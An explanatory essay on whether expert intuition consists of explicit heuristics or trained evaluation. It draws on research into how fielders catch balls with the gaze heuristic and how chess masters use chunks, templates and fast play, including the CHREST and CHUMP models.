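# Expert intuition: explicit heuristics or trained evaluation?

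## What it means to describe an intuition

Expert intuition is quick, practised judgement that the person making it cannot fully explain. A fielder running for a high ball in cricket or baseball is a simple example. When the ball goes up fifty metres away, the fielder sets off within about a second, usually in the right direction, and a few seconds later gets to where the ball is coming down. Most fielders cannot say how they do it. Chess masters, radiologists and fire commanders make similar judgements. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy describe the speed and ease with which experts pick out what matters in a situation as one of the hallmarks of expertise.

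People disagree about what lies behind such judgement. On one account, it consists of learned patterns and rules of thumb that someone could write down with enough patience. Psychologists call a rule of thumb a *heuristic*. It uses few cues, fits into a sentence or a short program, and is usually right. On the other account, the expert has become a *trained evaluator*, a system that turns a situation into a judgement through many weights set by experience and contains no written rules. The fielder is a good first example because researchers have written down a rule for the run, tested it, and asked people who can catch what they know about it.

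### The fielder's rule

Let α be the angle above the horizontal at which the fielder looks at the ball. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out how α changes for someone standing exactly where the ball will come down. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball spends T seconds in the air and approaches at a constant horizontal speed v. At time t its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). The tangent of α is the height divided by the distance, so T − t cancels:

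tan α = gt / 2v

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate for the whole flight. If the ball is going to drop short, the growth slows and then reverses; if it is going overhead, the growth speeds up. This suggests that a fielder can catch the ball without estimating where it will land, by running so that tan α keeps rising at a constant rate. When running in, the fielder speeds up if the rise slows and eases off if it quickens, and does the opposite when running back. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. It is the best-tested of a family of rules known as the *gaze heuristic*.

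Real balls do not fly in parabolas, and Chapman's fielder has to run at a constant speed, which real fielders do not do. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, gave a more general reason why the rule works. A fielder can misjudge a ball in two ways. It can drop in front, in which case α falls to 0°, or pass overhead, in which case α reaches 90° and its tangent becomes infinite. A tangent that rises at a steady rate cannot fall to zero or become infinite in a few seconds. So a fielder who is fast enough to keep the tangent rising steadily will meet the ball, however the air affects its path.

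They then filmed six skilled fielders, among them a professional footballer and a cricketer who played at professional level. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about fifty balls at each man, to land up to ten metres in front of him or behind him. The fielders' running speeds had no obvious pattern in common, since they accelerated all the way on long runs but accelerated and then slowed down on short ones. In both cases, though, tan α rose steadily, and only three of 42 randomly sampled successful catches departed reliably from this. When the ball was fired higher, so that it took about four seconds instead of three to reach much the same place, the one fielder tested ran more slowly and arrived with the ball instead of getting there early and waiting, which suggests that he did not know where it would land.

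The simpler rule often found in popular accounts, to keep the angle of gaze constant, does worse. A fielder who followed it while the ball was still rising would back away from a ball that would land in front of him. The rule makes more sense once the ball is falling.

Ordinary fly balls are a weak test of any such rule, since several theories predict successful catches along similar paths. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) therefore had twelve varsity baseball and softball players chase virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. A fielder who predicts the landing point from a mental model of normal flight should make specific errors on these paths. Brown University (2010) reported that the players' movements instead matched the cancelling of optical acceleration. However, the rule does not cover all of a fielder's skill. In *When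 a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that people do not use it to judge whether they could reach a ball.

### What fielders can say about it

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked eighteen people who thought themselves better than average at ball games how they knew whether to run forwards or back to catch a ball. Only a physics graduate student, working from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he got its use wrong. Some credited experience. The rest said they watched for the top of the ball's flight and judged from its position. That cannot be right, because fielders start running before the ball reaches the top, and they can't tell from underneath when it does.

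A second group of 24 students had the angle of gaze explained to them and then described how it would change for balls on five different paths. They did well on balls that fell short or flew over. For a ball caught at eye level, the angle rises all the way, but accuracy was 28 per cent because most of them thought their gaze would go up and then come down with the ball. They were as confident in this answer as in the ones they got right.

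The third experiment made the question about as easy as possible. Nine people caught balls while attending to their own gaze, and straight after each throw they chose one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. On the catch nearest to eye level, video showed everyone's gaze rising throughout. One person chose the correct description, six said their gaze rose and then stayed level, and two said it dropped sharply at the end.

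Critics of the idea of unconscious knowledge had argued that some knowledge might be stored in the connections between nerve cells, where nobody could be expected to report it, so a failure to report it would prove little. Reed and colleagues chose the direction of gaze to meet that objection, since anyone can in principle say whether they are looking up or down. They had to assume that the gaze rule is true. If it is false, their catchers were still wrong about where they had just been looking, but not necessarily about what guided them.

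### Stated, fitted and causal rules

"The fielder has a rule" can mean three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. A *stated rule* is one the expert gives when asked how they made the judgement. A *fitted rule* is one an observer writes that reproduces the expert's judgements, whether or not the expert uses it. A *causal rule* is one that the process producing the judgement carries out, so changing the rule would change the judgement. The students' stated rule, about the top of the flight, is false. The gaze heuristic is an excellent fitted rule, but that leaves open whether it is also causal.

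McLeod and Dienes wrote that their data do not show how fielders keep the rise steady, and that a fielder might never compute a tangent. Letting the angle itself rise more slowly as it gets larger would have the same effect.

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) raises a more serious doubt. It presents a rival model in which the fielder predicts where and when the ball will land from its apparent size and motion, its real size and the strength of gravity, and revises the estimate throughout the run. Under normal gravity, the paper reports, this model and the gaze rule produce almost the same paths, even in conditions like those of the Fink experiment. The researchers therefore had eleven volunteers in virtual reality run after balls that fell under gravity that was normal, ten per cent weaker or ten per cent stronger. The paths shifted with gravity in a way that the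 predictive model reproduced and the gaze rule did not, even after the researchers gave the gaze rule extra adjustable parameters. In the best fit, people relied on the Earth's gravity for about a fifth of their estimate and on what they saw for the rest.

One experiment with eleven people, no air resistance and no real ball to catch does not overturn the gaze heuristic, but it does show how a rule can fit ordinary catches for decades and still be the wrong account of the process. Another candidate model treats catching as a problem of optimal control, and *Computational elements of natural vision* sets it beside several gaze rules. In work of this kind, as Aguado and López-Moliner describe it, a simulated fielder switches between steering by the ball and predicting its motion, depending on how uncertain its view is and how long the flight lasts. If something like that is right, the gaze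 heuristic describes how good control looks to an observer. Aguado and López-Moliner are cautious about their own model too, and do not insist that the brain stores a value for gravity.

The philosopher W. V. Quine had met the same difficulty in linguistics. In a 1970 paper he distinguished behaviour that *fits* a rule, meaning that the rule truly describes it, from behaviour that a rule *guides*, meaning that the person knows the rule and can state it. Two different grammars may pick out exactly the same sentences as correct English. A native speaker's behaviour fits both, but the speaker is guided by neither in Quine's sense, so he asked what it could mean to say that one of them was really in the speaker's head. His definition of guidance combines being able to state a rule with using it, which the example of the fielder shows to be separate. But anyone who infers from a good fit that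 a rule causes the behaviour still has to answer his question. The answer has to come from conditions in which the rival rules predict different behaviour, such as altered gravity, or from intervening in the process itself.

Stating the rules behind an intuition is also difficult because, as the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked, "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit. He also saw that a rule may not help even when someone can state it. A physicist can write down how sharply a cyclist must turn the handlebars, at a given speed and angle of lean, to stay upright, but nobody has learned to ride from the formula. Sometimes, though, a few words can convey a judgement. Chudnoff (2019), in *In Search of Intuition*, imagines a physics student to whom two problems look alike because both involve a slope. After an expert points out the features that matter,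 the problems look different to the student too, and the student has the expert's intuition without having acquired the expertise.

### Four views of what the expert has learned

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that intuition was "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In Gobet and Chassy's account of his theory, experts have the same limits on attention and short-term memory as everyone else, but they have stored a huge number of familiar patterns, or chunks, and linked them to actions. Each link is a *production*, a rule for which action to consider when a pattern appears. For example, a chess player sees a certain arrangement of pawns around the king and immediately thinks of sacrificing a bishop. The player remembers a move that once had to be worked out slowly. It has often been good in similar positions, though it may not be the best one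 available in this one. On this view, an expert's intuition can be written down as a very long list of productions.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer expects a much shorter description. He thinks gut feelings rest on simple rules of thumb of which we are mostly unaware, and his favourite example is the gaze heuristic for catching a ball. In *Embodied Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (2021) contrasts it with Richard Dawkins's suggestion that a catcher behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations". Gigerenzer objects that "as if" describes the result and leaves out the procedure. He finds such rules even in ants. A scout ant measures a possible nest by wandering about in it and laying a scent trail, then coming back and counting how often it crosses the trail on a second walk. It crosses more often in a smaller nest, and almost twice as often in a site half the required size. The ant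 can't state its rule, and Gigerenzer sees no reason to treat a person's inability to state one as evidence that the person isn't using one.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and fierce critic of early artificial intelligence, thought that both had mistaken the beginner for the expert. He and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but leave them behind as they gain experience, until they see a situation whole and respond to it. In routine cases experts simply "do what normally works". Gobet and Chassy point out that Dreyfus and Simon, despite the bitterness between them, agreed that intuition is fast, takes long practice and begins in perception. Dreyfus's account was weakest on the mechanism behind intuition. The brothers considered the idea that the brain works like a hologram, then turned to artificial neural networks, and by 1992 Hubert Dreyfus expected the networks to fail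 as well.

An artificial neural network is a program that does simple arithmetic in layers. It takes in numbers that describe a situation. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The last layer's output is the judgement. The weights start out random, so the first judgements are worthless. In the most common kind of training, a training program takes an example with a known answer, measures the error in the network's output, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that error, and adjusts each weight a little in that direction. After many examples, the errors become small. People choose the layout, the examples and the measure of error, but the training process sets the weights.

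A network can also get its weights through selection. Reed and colleagues describe how Peter McLeod and a colleague gave simple networks the changing angle of gaze as input and let them set the acceleration of a run toward a ball. They kept the variants that got closest to the ball and mixed them to make the next generation. After about fifty rounds, they had a network that reached the ball on time. It ran so that the angle rose at a decreasing rate, just as people do, although no line of the program contained that instruction. Reed and colleagues think that in human catchers, too, the weights carry out a rule that doesn't exist anywhere as a sentence.

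In a network that small, the rule and the weights are nearly equivalent, but the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that in general they are not. He distinguished a *conscious rule interpreter*, which a person uses when following a recipe or a beginner's instructions, from an *intuitive processor*, which handles skilled perception and judgement. He took the intuitive processor to be a network whose individual units don't represent anything we have a word for. Its behaviour follows exact laws, but these describe activity and weights. A description in ordinary concepts, such as "king safety" or "the patient looks ill", can be only approximately true of it, much as Newton's mechanics is only approximately true of a quantum world. If Smolensky is right, heuristics can describe an expert very well, but they will become unreliable when we need them to be precise.

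These views predict different results when someone tries to write down an expert's judgement. We can compare such attempts by asking the same four questions of each. What could be written down, whether a sentence, a formula or thousands of patterns? Did the expert write it, or did an observer? How much of the expert's performance did it reproduce, preferably on cases its author had not used in writing it? Does it describe how the expert actually judges, or would a quite different rule have fitted equally well?

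## Chess masters: chunks, templates and the programs built from them

Simon's claim that intuition is recognition came largely out of work on chess, where psychologists have described in most detail what experts recognise. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. To his surprise, masters considered better moves than weaker players but not noticeably more of them, and did not look much further ahead. The players differed far more in a memory test. After looking at an unfamiliar position from a master game for a few seconds, de Groot's grandmaster put back 93 per cent of the pieces correctly, while his weakest subject, a strong amateur, managed barely half.

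### Five seconds at the board

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (two grades below master on the American scale) and a beginner. They took twenty positions from published games, half from the middle game and half from the endgame, and made eight more by randomly rearranging the pieces of real positions. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt what he could on an empty board. The master did worse than de Groot's masters had. He complained that some positions looked unreasonable and that others were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces, so Chase and Simon added nine quieter positions from a book of chess puzzles.

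| First attempt | Master | Class A | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct, middle game (24–26 on the board) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces correct, endgame (12–15 on the board) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Puzzle positions, share correct | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Pieces in the first chunk, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Chunks recalled per middle-game position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On the random boards, the stronger players no longer did better. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that his short-term memory held about seven items, like anyone else's, but that one item could be a whole group of pieces he already knew.

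To show this, Chase and Simon had to identify the chunks. They could not ask the players, who take in a board too fast to report how they do it. Instead, they set a second task in which the player copied a position that stayed in view on another board, looking across as often as he liked. They assumed that he picked up one chunk with each look. A camera recorded the timing. Pieces placed after the same look usually followed each other within two seconds, whereas a fresh look took about three. They therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as the boundary between two chunks.

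They then checked whether the boundary separated groups of related pieces. Two pieces counted as related if one attacked or defended the other, or if they stood on neighbouring squares, had the same colour or were of the same type. Of all the possible pairs of pieces on the boards, 32 per cent had none of these relations. The figure was 3 per cent for pieces that the players put down within two seconds of each other, and 26 per cent, not far from chance, for pieces separated by a longer pause. So the longer pauses do fall between groups of related pieces.

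Most of the master's chunks were ordinary. Of the 77 he produced in fourteen positions, more than three-quarters were pawn chains, castled kings with their pawns, or clusters of pieces of one colour, such as two rooks defending each other. A few less obvious chunks grouped attacking pieces that often had no direct relation except their common target, usually the enemy king. Chase and Simon picked out the eighteen strongest attacks in these positions, and in eleven of them the master had grouped at least two of the attacking pieces.

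Recognising a particular game did not help the master much. He recognised four of the nine puzzle positions within a second but recalled them only slightly better than the rest, 83 per cent against 79. Contrary to the theory, he recalled more chunks than weaker players as well as bigger ones. If every player has the same short-term memory, only the size of the chunks should differ. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise his chunks into larger wholes, or fill some gaps from his general knowledge of what such positions look like.

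Another difficulty was that a player who picks up several pieces at once cannot show a chunk larger than his hand can hold, as Gobet and Simon (1998) pointed out in *Expert Chess Memory*. The 1973 experiment also had only one master, who was out of practice. When Gobet and Simon had players rebuild positions on a computer screen, the two-second boundary held up, but the masters' chunks were much larger, averaging up to seventeen pieces, where Chase and Simon had expected six or seven at most.

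Other researchers have found much the same groups without timing players. Some asked players to draw lines around the pieces that belonged together. Others showed a position in instalments and found that players remembered more when each instalment was a chunk than when it was a column of the board. Players even remembered more this way than when they saw the whole position for the same twelve seconds. Yet masters who describe a position after a brief look hardly ever mention these groups. They talk instead about the opening it came from or the main plan. Gobet and Simon report two possible reasons: the groups may be too obvious to mention, or masters may have no words for them. Either way, the list of chunks comes from researchers' observations rather than from any master's own account.

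### Counting the patterns

The figure of 50,000 chunks, which textbooks often repeat, comes from MAPP, a program that Simon wrote with Kevin Gilmartin in 1973 to simulate the recall task. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, MAPP picked a conspicuous piece, checked whether the pieces around it formed a known cluster, and if so stored a label for that cluster. It repeated this until it ran out of conspicuous pieces or had seven labels, then decoded the labels back into pieces on squares.

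MAPP remembered more than Class A players but less than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from the number of patterns it had stored to estimate how many it would need to match a master. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) gives their answer as between 10,000 and 100,000; the round figure of 50,000 was adopted later for convenience. Simon and Chase noted that a competent speaker of English knows a similar number of words, and thought a player would need at least ten years to learn that many patterns. The estimate is rough, since its two ends differ by a factor of ten and the programmers chose which patterns MAPP learned.

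Chess masters appear to keep some of their advantage in recall even on random boards, although the finding that they lose all of it became a standard result in psychology. That finding was odd from the start, because someone who knows 50,000 patterns should come across a few of them by accident even in a jumble. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed thirteen experiments with viewing times of ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's own. A result of twelve out of thirteen would happen by luck about once in six hundred times.

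The advantage is small. On the Elo scale, where 2,000 points mark an expert and 2,200 a master, a player rated 400 points higher recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one. Most of the separate experiments had too few players to detect a difference of one piece. Masters also tended to put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, so their advantage didn't come from guessing more. So the correction supports the chunking theory. It is harder to reconcile with theories in which masters remember a position through its deeper meaning, because a random board has none.

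### CHREST

Chunks alone still did not explain two findings. First, chess players who do another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it forget very little, although the interruption should have emptied their short-term memory. Second, *Templates in Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes an experiment in which players looked at up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each, before recalling them all. The share they remembered fell with each added board, but the experts still recalled more than seven chunks could hold.

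Gobet and Simon's answer was the *template*, a large chunk with a fixed core and slots for details that vary from game to game. The core might be, for instance, the pawns and pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a certain opening. A player who recognises the core only needs to fill in the slots. Parts of this theory run as a program, CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures), which Gobet and Chassy describe step by step.

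CHREST has a simulated eye. Wherever the eye rests, it takes in the squares up to two steps away in every direction, 25 at most, and lists the pieces on them and their positions. If it rests on g2, in front of a castled white king, the list might be king g1, rook f1, pawns f2, g2 and h2, and knight f3.

The program then sorts the list through a *discrimination network*, a branching series of tests like a botanist's key for identifying plants. If there is a white pawn on g2, for example, the program follows that branch and checks whether the king is on g1, continuing until no further test applies. Each node in the network stores a group of pieces, such as the king on g1 with pawns on g2 and h2, and the group at the node where the sorting stops is the chunk the program has recognised. In the older chunking theory each test takes about ten milliseconds, so even a long series takes a fraction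 of a second.

The program then puts a pointer to the chunk in short-term memory, which holds only three chunks. When a fourth arrives, the oldest drops out, but the largest chunk found so far stays until the program finds a larger one. The program also unpacks the chunk into a "mind's eye", a temporary picture of the board on which it can trace the paths of pieces.

To choose where the eye moves next, CHREST checks the branches that lead down in the network from the largest chunk in memory. If the newest branch is the test "white pawn on f2", the eye goes to f2, and if the pawn is there, the program has found a larger chunk. Earlier learning thus determines where the program looks. If there is no such branch, the eye goes to a conspicuous piece or to a part of the board it has not visited. A beginner's eye moves mostly in this cruder way.

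The program uses the same mechanism to learn. When the group stored at a node matches the board but is incomplete, the program adds to the group, which takes two seconds. When the two conflict, for example because a pawn stands on h3 instead of h2, the program adds a new branch and node, which takes eight seconds. A template forms where a node already holds at least five elements and at least three of the nodes below it share something, such as a square, a type of piece or a smaller chunk. The shared item becomes a slot, which takes a quarter of a second to fill.

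Templates matter because a new branch takes eight seconds to form, so nobody can form a new chunk during a five-second look. But a player who recognises a template has time to fill several of its slots, and the filled slots survive an interruption because they are in long-term memory. At eight seconds each, 50,000 new branches would take only about 110 hours. Even if filling out the stored groups took several times as long, most of a master's ten years would have to be spent on something else, perhaps meeting the patterns in the first place or learning things that are not chunks.

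CHREST learns chunks automatically by scanning a large collection of positions from master games, expanding its network as it goes. It is then given the same memory tests as people. To reconstruct a position, it uses the chunks in short-term memory first, then the rest of its knowledge. If two chunks put different pieces on the same square, it chooses between them based on how often each placement has come up. It sometimes revises an earlier decision about a piece, as human players do.

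CHREST matches human players well on several kinds of behaviour. Its simulated eye rests on a spot for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters, and the times vary by about the same amount. It also covers a similar share of the board and of the most important squares in the position. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (Gobet and Simon, 2000) gave the program between one and sixty seconds to study real and random boards. According to Gobet and Chassy, the program reproduces how players of different strengths improve with more time, the number and size of the chunks they recall, their errors, and the masters' small advantage on random boards.

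CHREST took its main time parameters from EPAM, an earlier general model of learning and recognition, instead of fitting them to the chess data. This makes its match with the data stronger evidence, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost anything. The evidence that its templates are the right ones is weaker. Gobet and Chassy, both chess masters, looked at a sample and thought they corresponded reasonably well to typical positions, but Gobet had helped build the theory. All these tests concern how players see and remember a board, so they don't show whether masters also use the same chunks to choose moves.

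### CHUMP

Gobet and Peter Jansen tried to find out with a version of CHREST that chose moves. They called it CHUMP, for CHUnking of Moves and Patterns, and presented it at a computer chess conference in 1993. CHUMP has two networks. The first sorts groups of pieces, as CHREST's single network does, and the second sorts moves and sequences of moves.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *CHUMP* page describes how the program connects patterns to moves. For each training position, CHUMP scans the board and learns the groups of pieces it finds. It then stores the move the player made and links it to every recognised pattern that contains the moving piece on its starting square. If a link already exists, the program adds one to a count of how often the move has gone with the pattern. Each link is a production in Simon's sense, a rule for considering a particular move when particular pieces are present.

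To choose a move, CHUMP collects the patterns it recognises and the moves linked to them. It plays the move linked to the most patterns and breaks ties by the higher count. In an invented example, White has castled and has a bishop on d3, a knight on f3 and a pawn on e5, and the program recognises four patterns. The numbers in the table are the counts used to break ties.

| Recognised pattern | Rook f1 to e1 | Bishop takes pawn on h7 | Pawn h2 to h3 |
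|---|---|---|---|
| King g1, rook f1, pawns f2, g2, h2 | 25 | – | 40 |
| Rook f1, pawn f2, knight f3 | 6 | – | – |
| Bishop d3, knight f3, pawn e5 | – | 9 | – |
| Queen d1, bishop d3, pawn d4 | – | 3 | – |
| **Patterns in favour** | **2** | **2** | **1** |
| **Total count** | **31** | **12** | **40** |

The pawn move has the highest count, but CHUMP rejects it because only one pattern supports it. The other two moves have two patterns each, and CHUMP plays the rook move because it appeared more often in the training games. Taking on h7 gives up the bishop to draw the black king into the open. Sometimes this wins by force, and sometimes Black has a defence and White loses the bishop for nothing. A player has to work through Black's replies to find out which, and CHUMP never does. It rejects the sacrifice here, and would play it if one more pattern supported it, whether or not the sacrifice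 works.

Gobet and Jansen tested CHUMP by comparing the moves it proposed with those played in material that included the games of former world champion Mikhail Tal and endings of queen against rook. It improved with training in every case. They made the task easier by allowing it twenty patterns in short-term memory, compared with seven in their simulations of people. Gobet and Chassy report that it still played weakly.

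They give two reasons. The first is the lack of look-ahead, which fits CHUMP's results, since the program did better in positions that required general judgement than in those that required exact calculation. Gobet later combined recognition with look-ahead in another model, SEARCH. The second reason is that CHUMP had learned only a small part of what a master knows. Its productions linked groups of pieces to moves, whereas a master presumably also has productions that link an idea, such as a weak square or an exposed king, to a plan. The second reason probably deserves more weight, because trained networks have since played strong chess without any look-ahead.

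The voting rule also has a simpler problem, which Gobet and Chassy don't discuss. It counts each pattern as separate evidence, but chunks overlap, and two that share a rook and a pawn may both support the same rook move for the same reason. The rule also favors moves that are common in master games, though the best move in a given position may be rare. So CHUMP's failure is weak evidence about whether masters rely on patterns, but it does show that a store of patterns with moves attached is not enough.

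### Holding's objections

The psychologist Dennis Holding was the chunking theory's most persistent critic. In a 1985 book and a 1992 article, he cited about forty findings against it and proposed his own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge). He argued that strong players win because they look ahead better and judge the resulting positions better, and that both skills depend more on general knowledge than on knowing particular groups of pieces. Gobet and Simon replied point by point in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998).

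They accepted two of his criticisms. Players store chess positions in long-term memory faster than the 1973 theory allowed, and Chase and Simon's chunks were too small to explain the understanding that masters show. Templates were meant to correct both problems.

They rejected other objections. More than half of the master's chunks in the 1973 study contained pawn chains, and Holding objected that pawns suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon answered that a player can tell from the pawns where the other pieces belong. For example, a knight is well placed in front of an isolated pawn, one with no neighbouring pawns to defend it. Holding also took the theory to mean that masters get good ideas only from the position in front of them. But Chase and Simon had said that recognition continues during look-ahead, when the player imagines a move and sees new patterns in the resulting position that suggest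 the next one.

The most awkward evidence came from an experiment that Holding published with R. I. Reynolds in 1982. They showed players partly random positions and asked them both to recall the position and to find the best move. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker ones, but they searched more effectively for a good move. Gobet and Simon replied that a memory test on the first position does not measure the patterns that a player meets a few moves later. That is a fair defence, but if patterns can always turn up in the positions a player imagines, recall of the board no longer tests the theory's account of how players choose moves, and a different test is needed.

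In a better test, the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave players positions with two ways to force mate, a familiar one that took more moves and an unusual one that took fewer. They tended to choose the familiar one. Players who rely on stored patterns should make this mistake, whereas players who simply look ahead should find the shorter mate first. The result therefore favours the view that patterns cause the choice and don't just describe it well.

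SEEK is weak in a different way, because Holding never said how a player stores general knowledge, how fast the player learns it, or how the player picks out the few moves worth examining. Gobet and Simon therefore saw SEEK less as a rival than as an incomplete theory that recognition could complete. They were defending their own theory, but CHREST, unlike SEEK, does make numerical predictions that can be shown to be wrong.

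### How long is the list?

Holding also thought that 50,000 chunks were far too many. If a chunk records only how the pieces stand to one another, and not which squares they occupy, then one chunk can cover the same formation on either side of the board or a square further up, and as few as 2,500 might be enough. But when Saariluoma and, separately, Gobet and Simon mirrored real positions or shifted them across the board, players remembered them less well than the originals. So chunks do contain information about squares. Still, recall did not fall to the level of random boards in any result that Gobet and Simon describe, and the drop does not by itself show that 50,000 is the right number.

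In 2010, Alexandre Linhares and Anna Freitas took the argument for abstraction further, proposing that experts recognise experiences rather than patterns. They argued that chess is a game of pressure, open lines, tight or loose defences, and old plans adapted to new positions. A bishop and a queen aimed along the same diagonal may play the same part in an attack, although they are different pieces. Linhares and Freitas also argued that CHREST and CHUMP did not account for such things, that a chess chunk must contain meaning, and that Chase and Simon had drawn conclusions that did not follow from their data.

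Gobet and Simon had already given part of an answer in *Expert Chess Memory*. Besides pieces and slots, a template contains pointers to plans, moves, strategic ideas and other templates. Chase and Simon had also noticed that some of their master's chunks were held together by a common target rather than by a simple relation on the board. And shifting a position sideways would not affect a purely abstract memory. The theory therefore has more room for meaning than the programs do. CHUMP attached only moves to its patterns. CHREST's successes in recalling and scanning a board do not show that it has what a player would call a plan, so Linhares and Freitas's criticism still holds on this point.

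The dispute matters because the number of chunks determines how much someone would have to write to describe an expert's intuition. CHREST is fully explicit, in that a reader can follow every test in its network and see exactly why it recognised a given group of pieces. But if each chunk took one line, at fifty lines a page, 50,000 chunks would fill a thousand pages and Holding's 2,500 would fill fifty. A single entry may be a good heuristic, but the whole collection would be far longer than the short list of rules that Gigerenzer hopes for.

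The hand-written part of CHREST is short and covers how to move the eye, when to grow a branch and when to open a slot. It contains almost no advice on how to play chess. The program got its chess knowledge by going through master games without a teacher. In this respect it resembles a trained evaluator, although it has readable tests where a neural network has weights.

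## Chess at speed: is the master's judgement holistic?

CHREST builds its representation of a board from chunks, one simulated glance at a time. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought instead that a chess master remembers a position as "an unanalyzable whole", and that a new position brings to mind what worked in a similar one. Much of the evidence on this question comes from fast chess. A player with five seconds to move has little time to reason, so any remaining skill should be mostly intuition.

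People who call the master's judgement holistic may mean that it is fast, that it works on the whole position rather than on parts of it, or that nobody could write it down as rules. These claims are independent, so a result about speed doesn't settle the other two. The CHREST model recognises a chunk in a fraction of a second, but it works on parts of the position and uses tests that are written down explicitly. A neural network can process all 64 squares at once, and a simple formula may still fit its output.

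### Five stages

The Dreyfuses set out their theory in *Mind over Machine*. A *novice* learns facts and rules from a teacher and applies them regardless of the situation, such as counting a rook as worth more than a knight in every chess position. An *advanced beginner* has met enough real cases to notice things that matter only in context. A *competent* player makes conscious plans and fits smaller decisions into them. A *proficient* player sees at once what is important but still has to work out what to do. An *expert* both understands and acts without deliberation.

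The Dreyfus brothers supported these stages mostly with anecdotes and appeals to the reader's own experience. Gobet and Chassy object that someone can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfuses accepted this, but it means that a stage describes how a person handles a certain kind of problem, not the person's overall progress. The theory also fits physics badly, because it holds that learners move from abstract rules to concrete cases, yet experienced physicists see the principle behind a problem where beginners see only its surface. Gobet and Chassy think experts get quicker at recognising concrete cases and better at abstraction at the same time.

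The brothers argued against Simon that a position contains several chunks, which may suggest several moves, and that his theory has no way to choose among them. Gobet and Chassy reply that the problem is even worse, since a single chunk can suggest several moves, but that it is familiar in programs built from productions and has several known solutions. CHUMP solved it with a vote, which shows how a store of patterns can settle on a move. But CHUMP played weakly, so it is still unclear whether this method can produce good moves.

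The Dreyfus theory has much the same gap. Most middle-game positions are new, so a master who remembers whole positions has to find the most similar one in memory. A pawn on h3 instead of h2 may make no difference, or it may lose the game. Something has to determine which differences matter, and calling the remembered positions "whole" does not explain what does.

### The adding test

The Dreyfus brothers tested their idea on an international master, who played at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him at roughly one a second. They reported that he "more than held his own" against "a slightly weaker, but master level, player". They concluded that an expert can play fluently even when he has no time to see problems and make plans.

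Gobet and Chassy point out that the report omits the difference in strength between the two players, whether the international master played differently when he was not adding, and how the unusual conditions affected his opponent. These gaps matter because, if he normally scored 75 per cent against this opponent and scored 55 per cent while adding, he more than held his own but played about 150 Elo points below his usual strength.

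The neuroscientist Trevor Robbins and colleagues published controlled experiments of this kind in 1996. They tested players with and without a second task that occupied one part of working memory. Blocking silent speech did not affect how well players remembered briefly shown positions. Recall got worse when players worked a keypad, which occupies spatial memory, or said random letters, which occupies the system that directs attention. The players then had to find the best move in tactical positions, where a short, exact calculation decides the game. Saying random letters impaired this much more than it had impaired memory. Strong players were affected as much as weak ones, although strong players should have been affected less if intuition had replaced deliberate thought.

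A defender of the Dreyfuses could answer that the international master won by long-range judgement, which tactical puzzles do not measure. Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely, because nearly every game between masters reaches a point where tactics become crucial.

### Taking away time

The best-known evidence for fast recognition comes from blitz, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that if chess skill lies mainly in fast processes, players should rank in about the same order at blitz as at normal speed. In three samples of blitz tournaments, where players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time, the results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9).

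This figure does not mean that recognition makes up 81 per cent of chess skill. If every player's rating were exactly 300 Elo points lower in blitz, the correlation would be perfect, even though slow thinking added 300 points to everyone's rating. Players who recognise more patterns may also calculate better, since practice improves both. Players can also calculate during blitz. Chang and Lane (2016), in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*, analysed move times and blunders and found that stronger players looked ahead more than weaker ones even in five-minute games. They sometimes spent more than a minute and a half on a single move.

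Burns also found that having less time narrows the gap between players, but less so among strong players, as one would expect if they relied more on recognition. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, concluded instead that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. They studied games played on an online server at various time limits, as well as world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well when they had less time.

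In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) examined matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once, which left him less time per move than his opponents and far less than he usually had. They reported that he played only slightly below his normal rating. With four later matches added, his median performance was 2682, well above the level of an ordinary grandmaster. Van Harreveld and colleagues questioned the word "slightly", since a loss of 100 points would have dropped him from first in the world to about tenth. Both descriptions are fair, because he kept most of his strength without much look-ahead but lost roughly the margin that separated him from his closest rivals.

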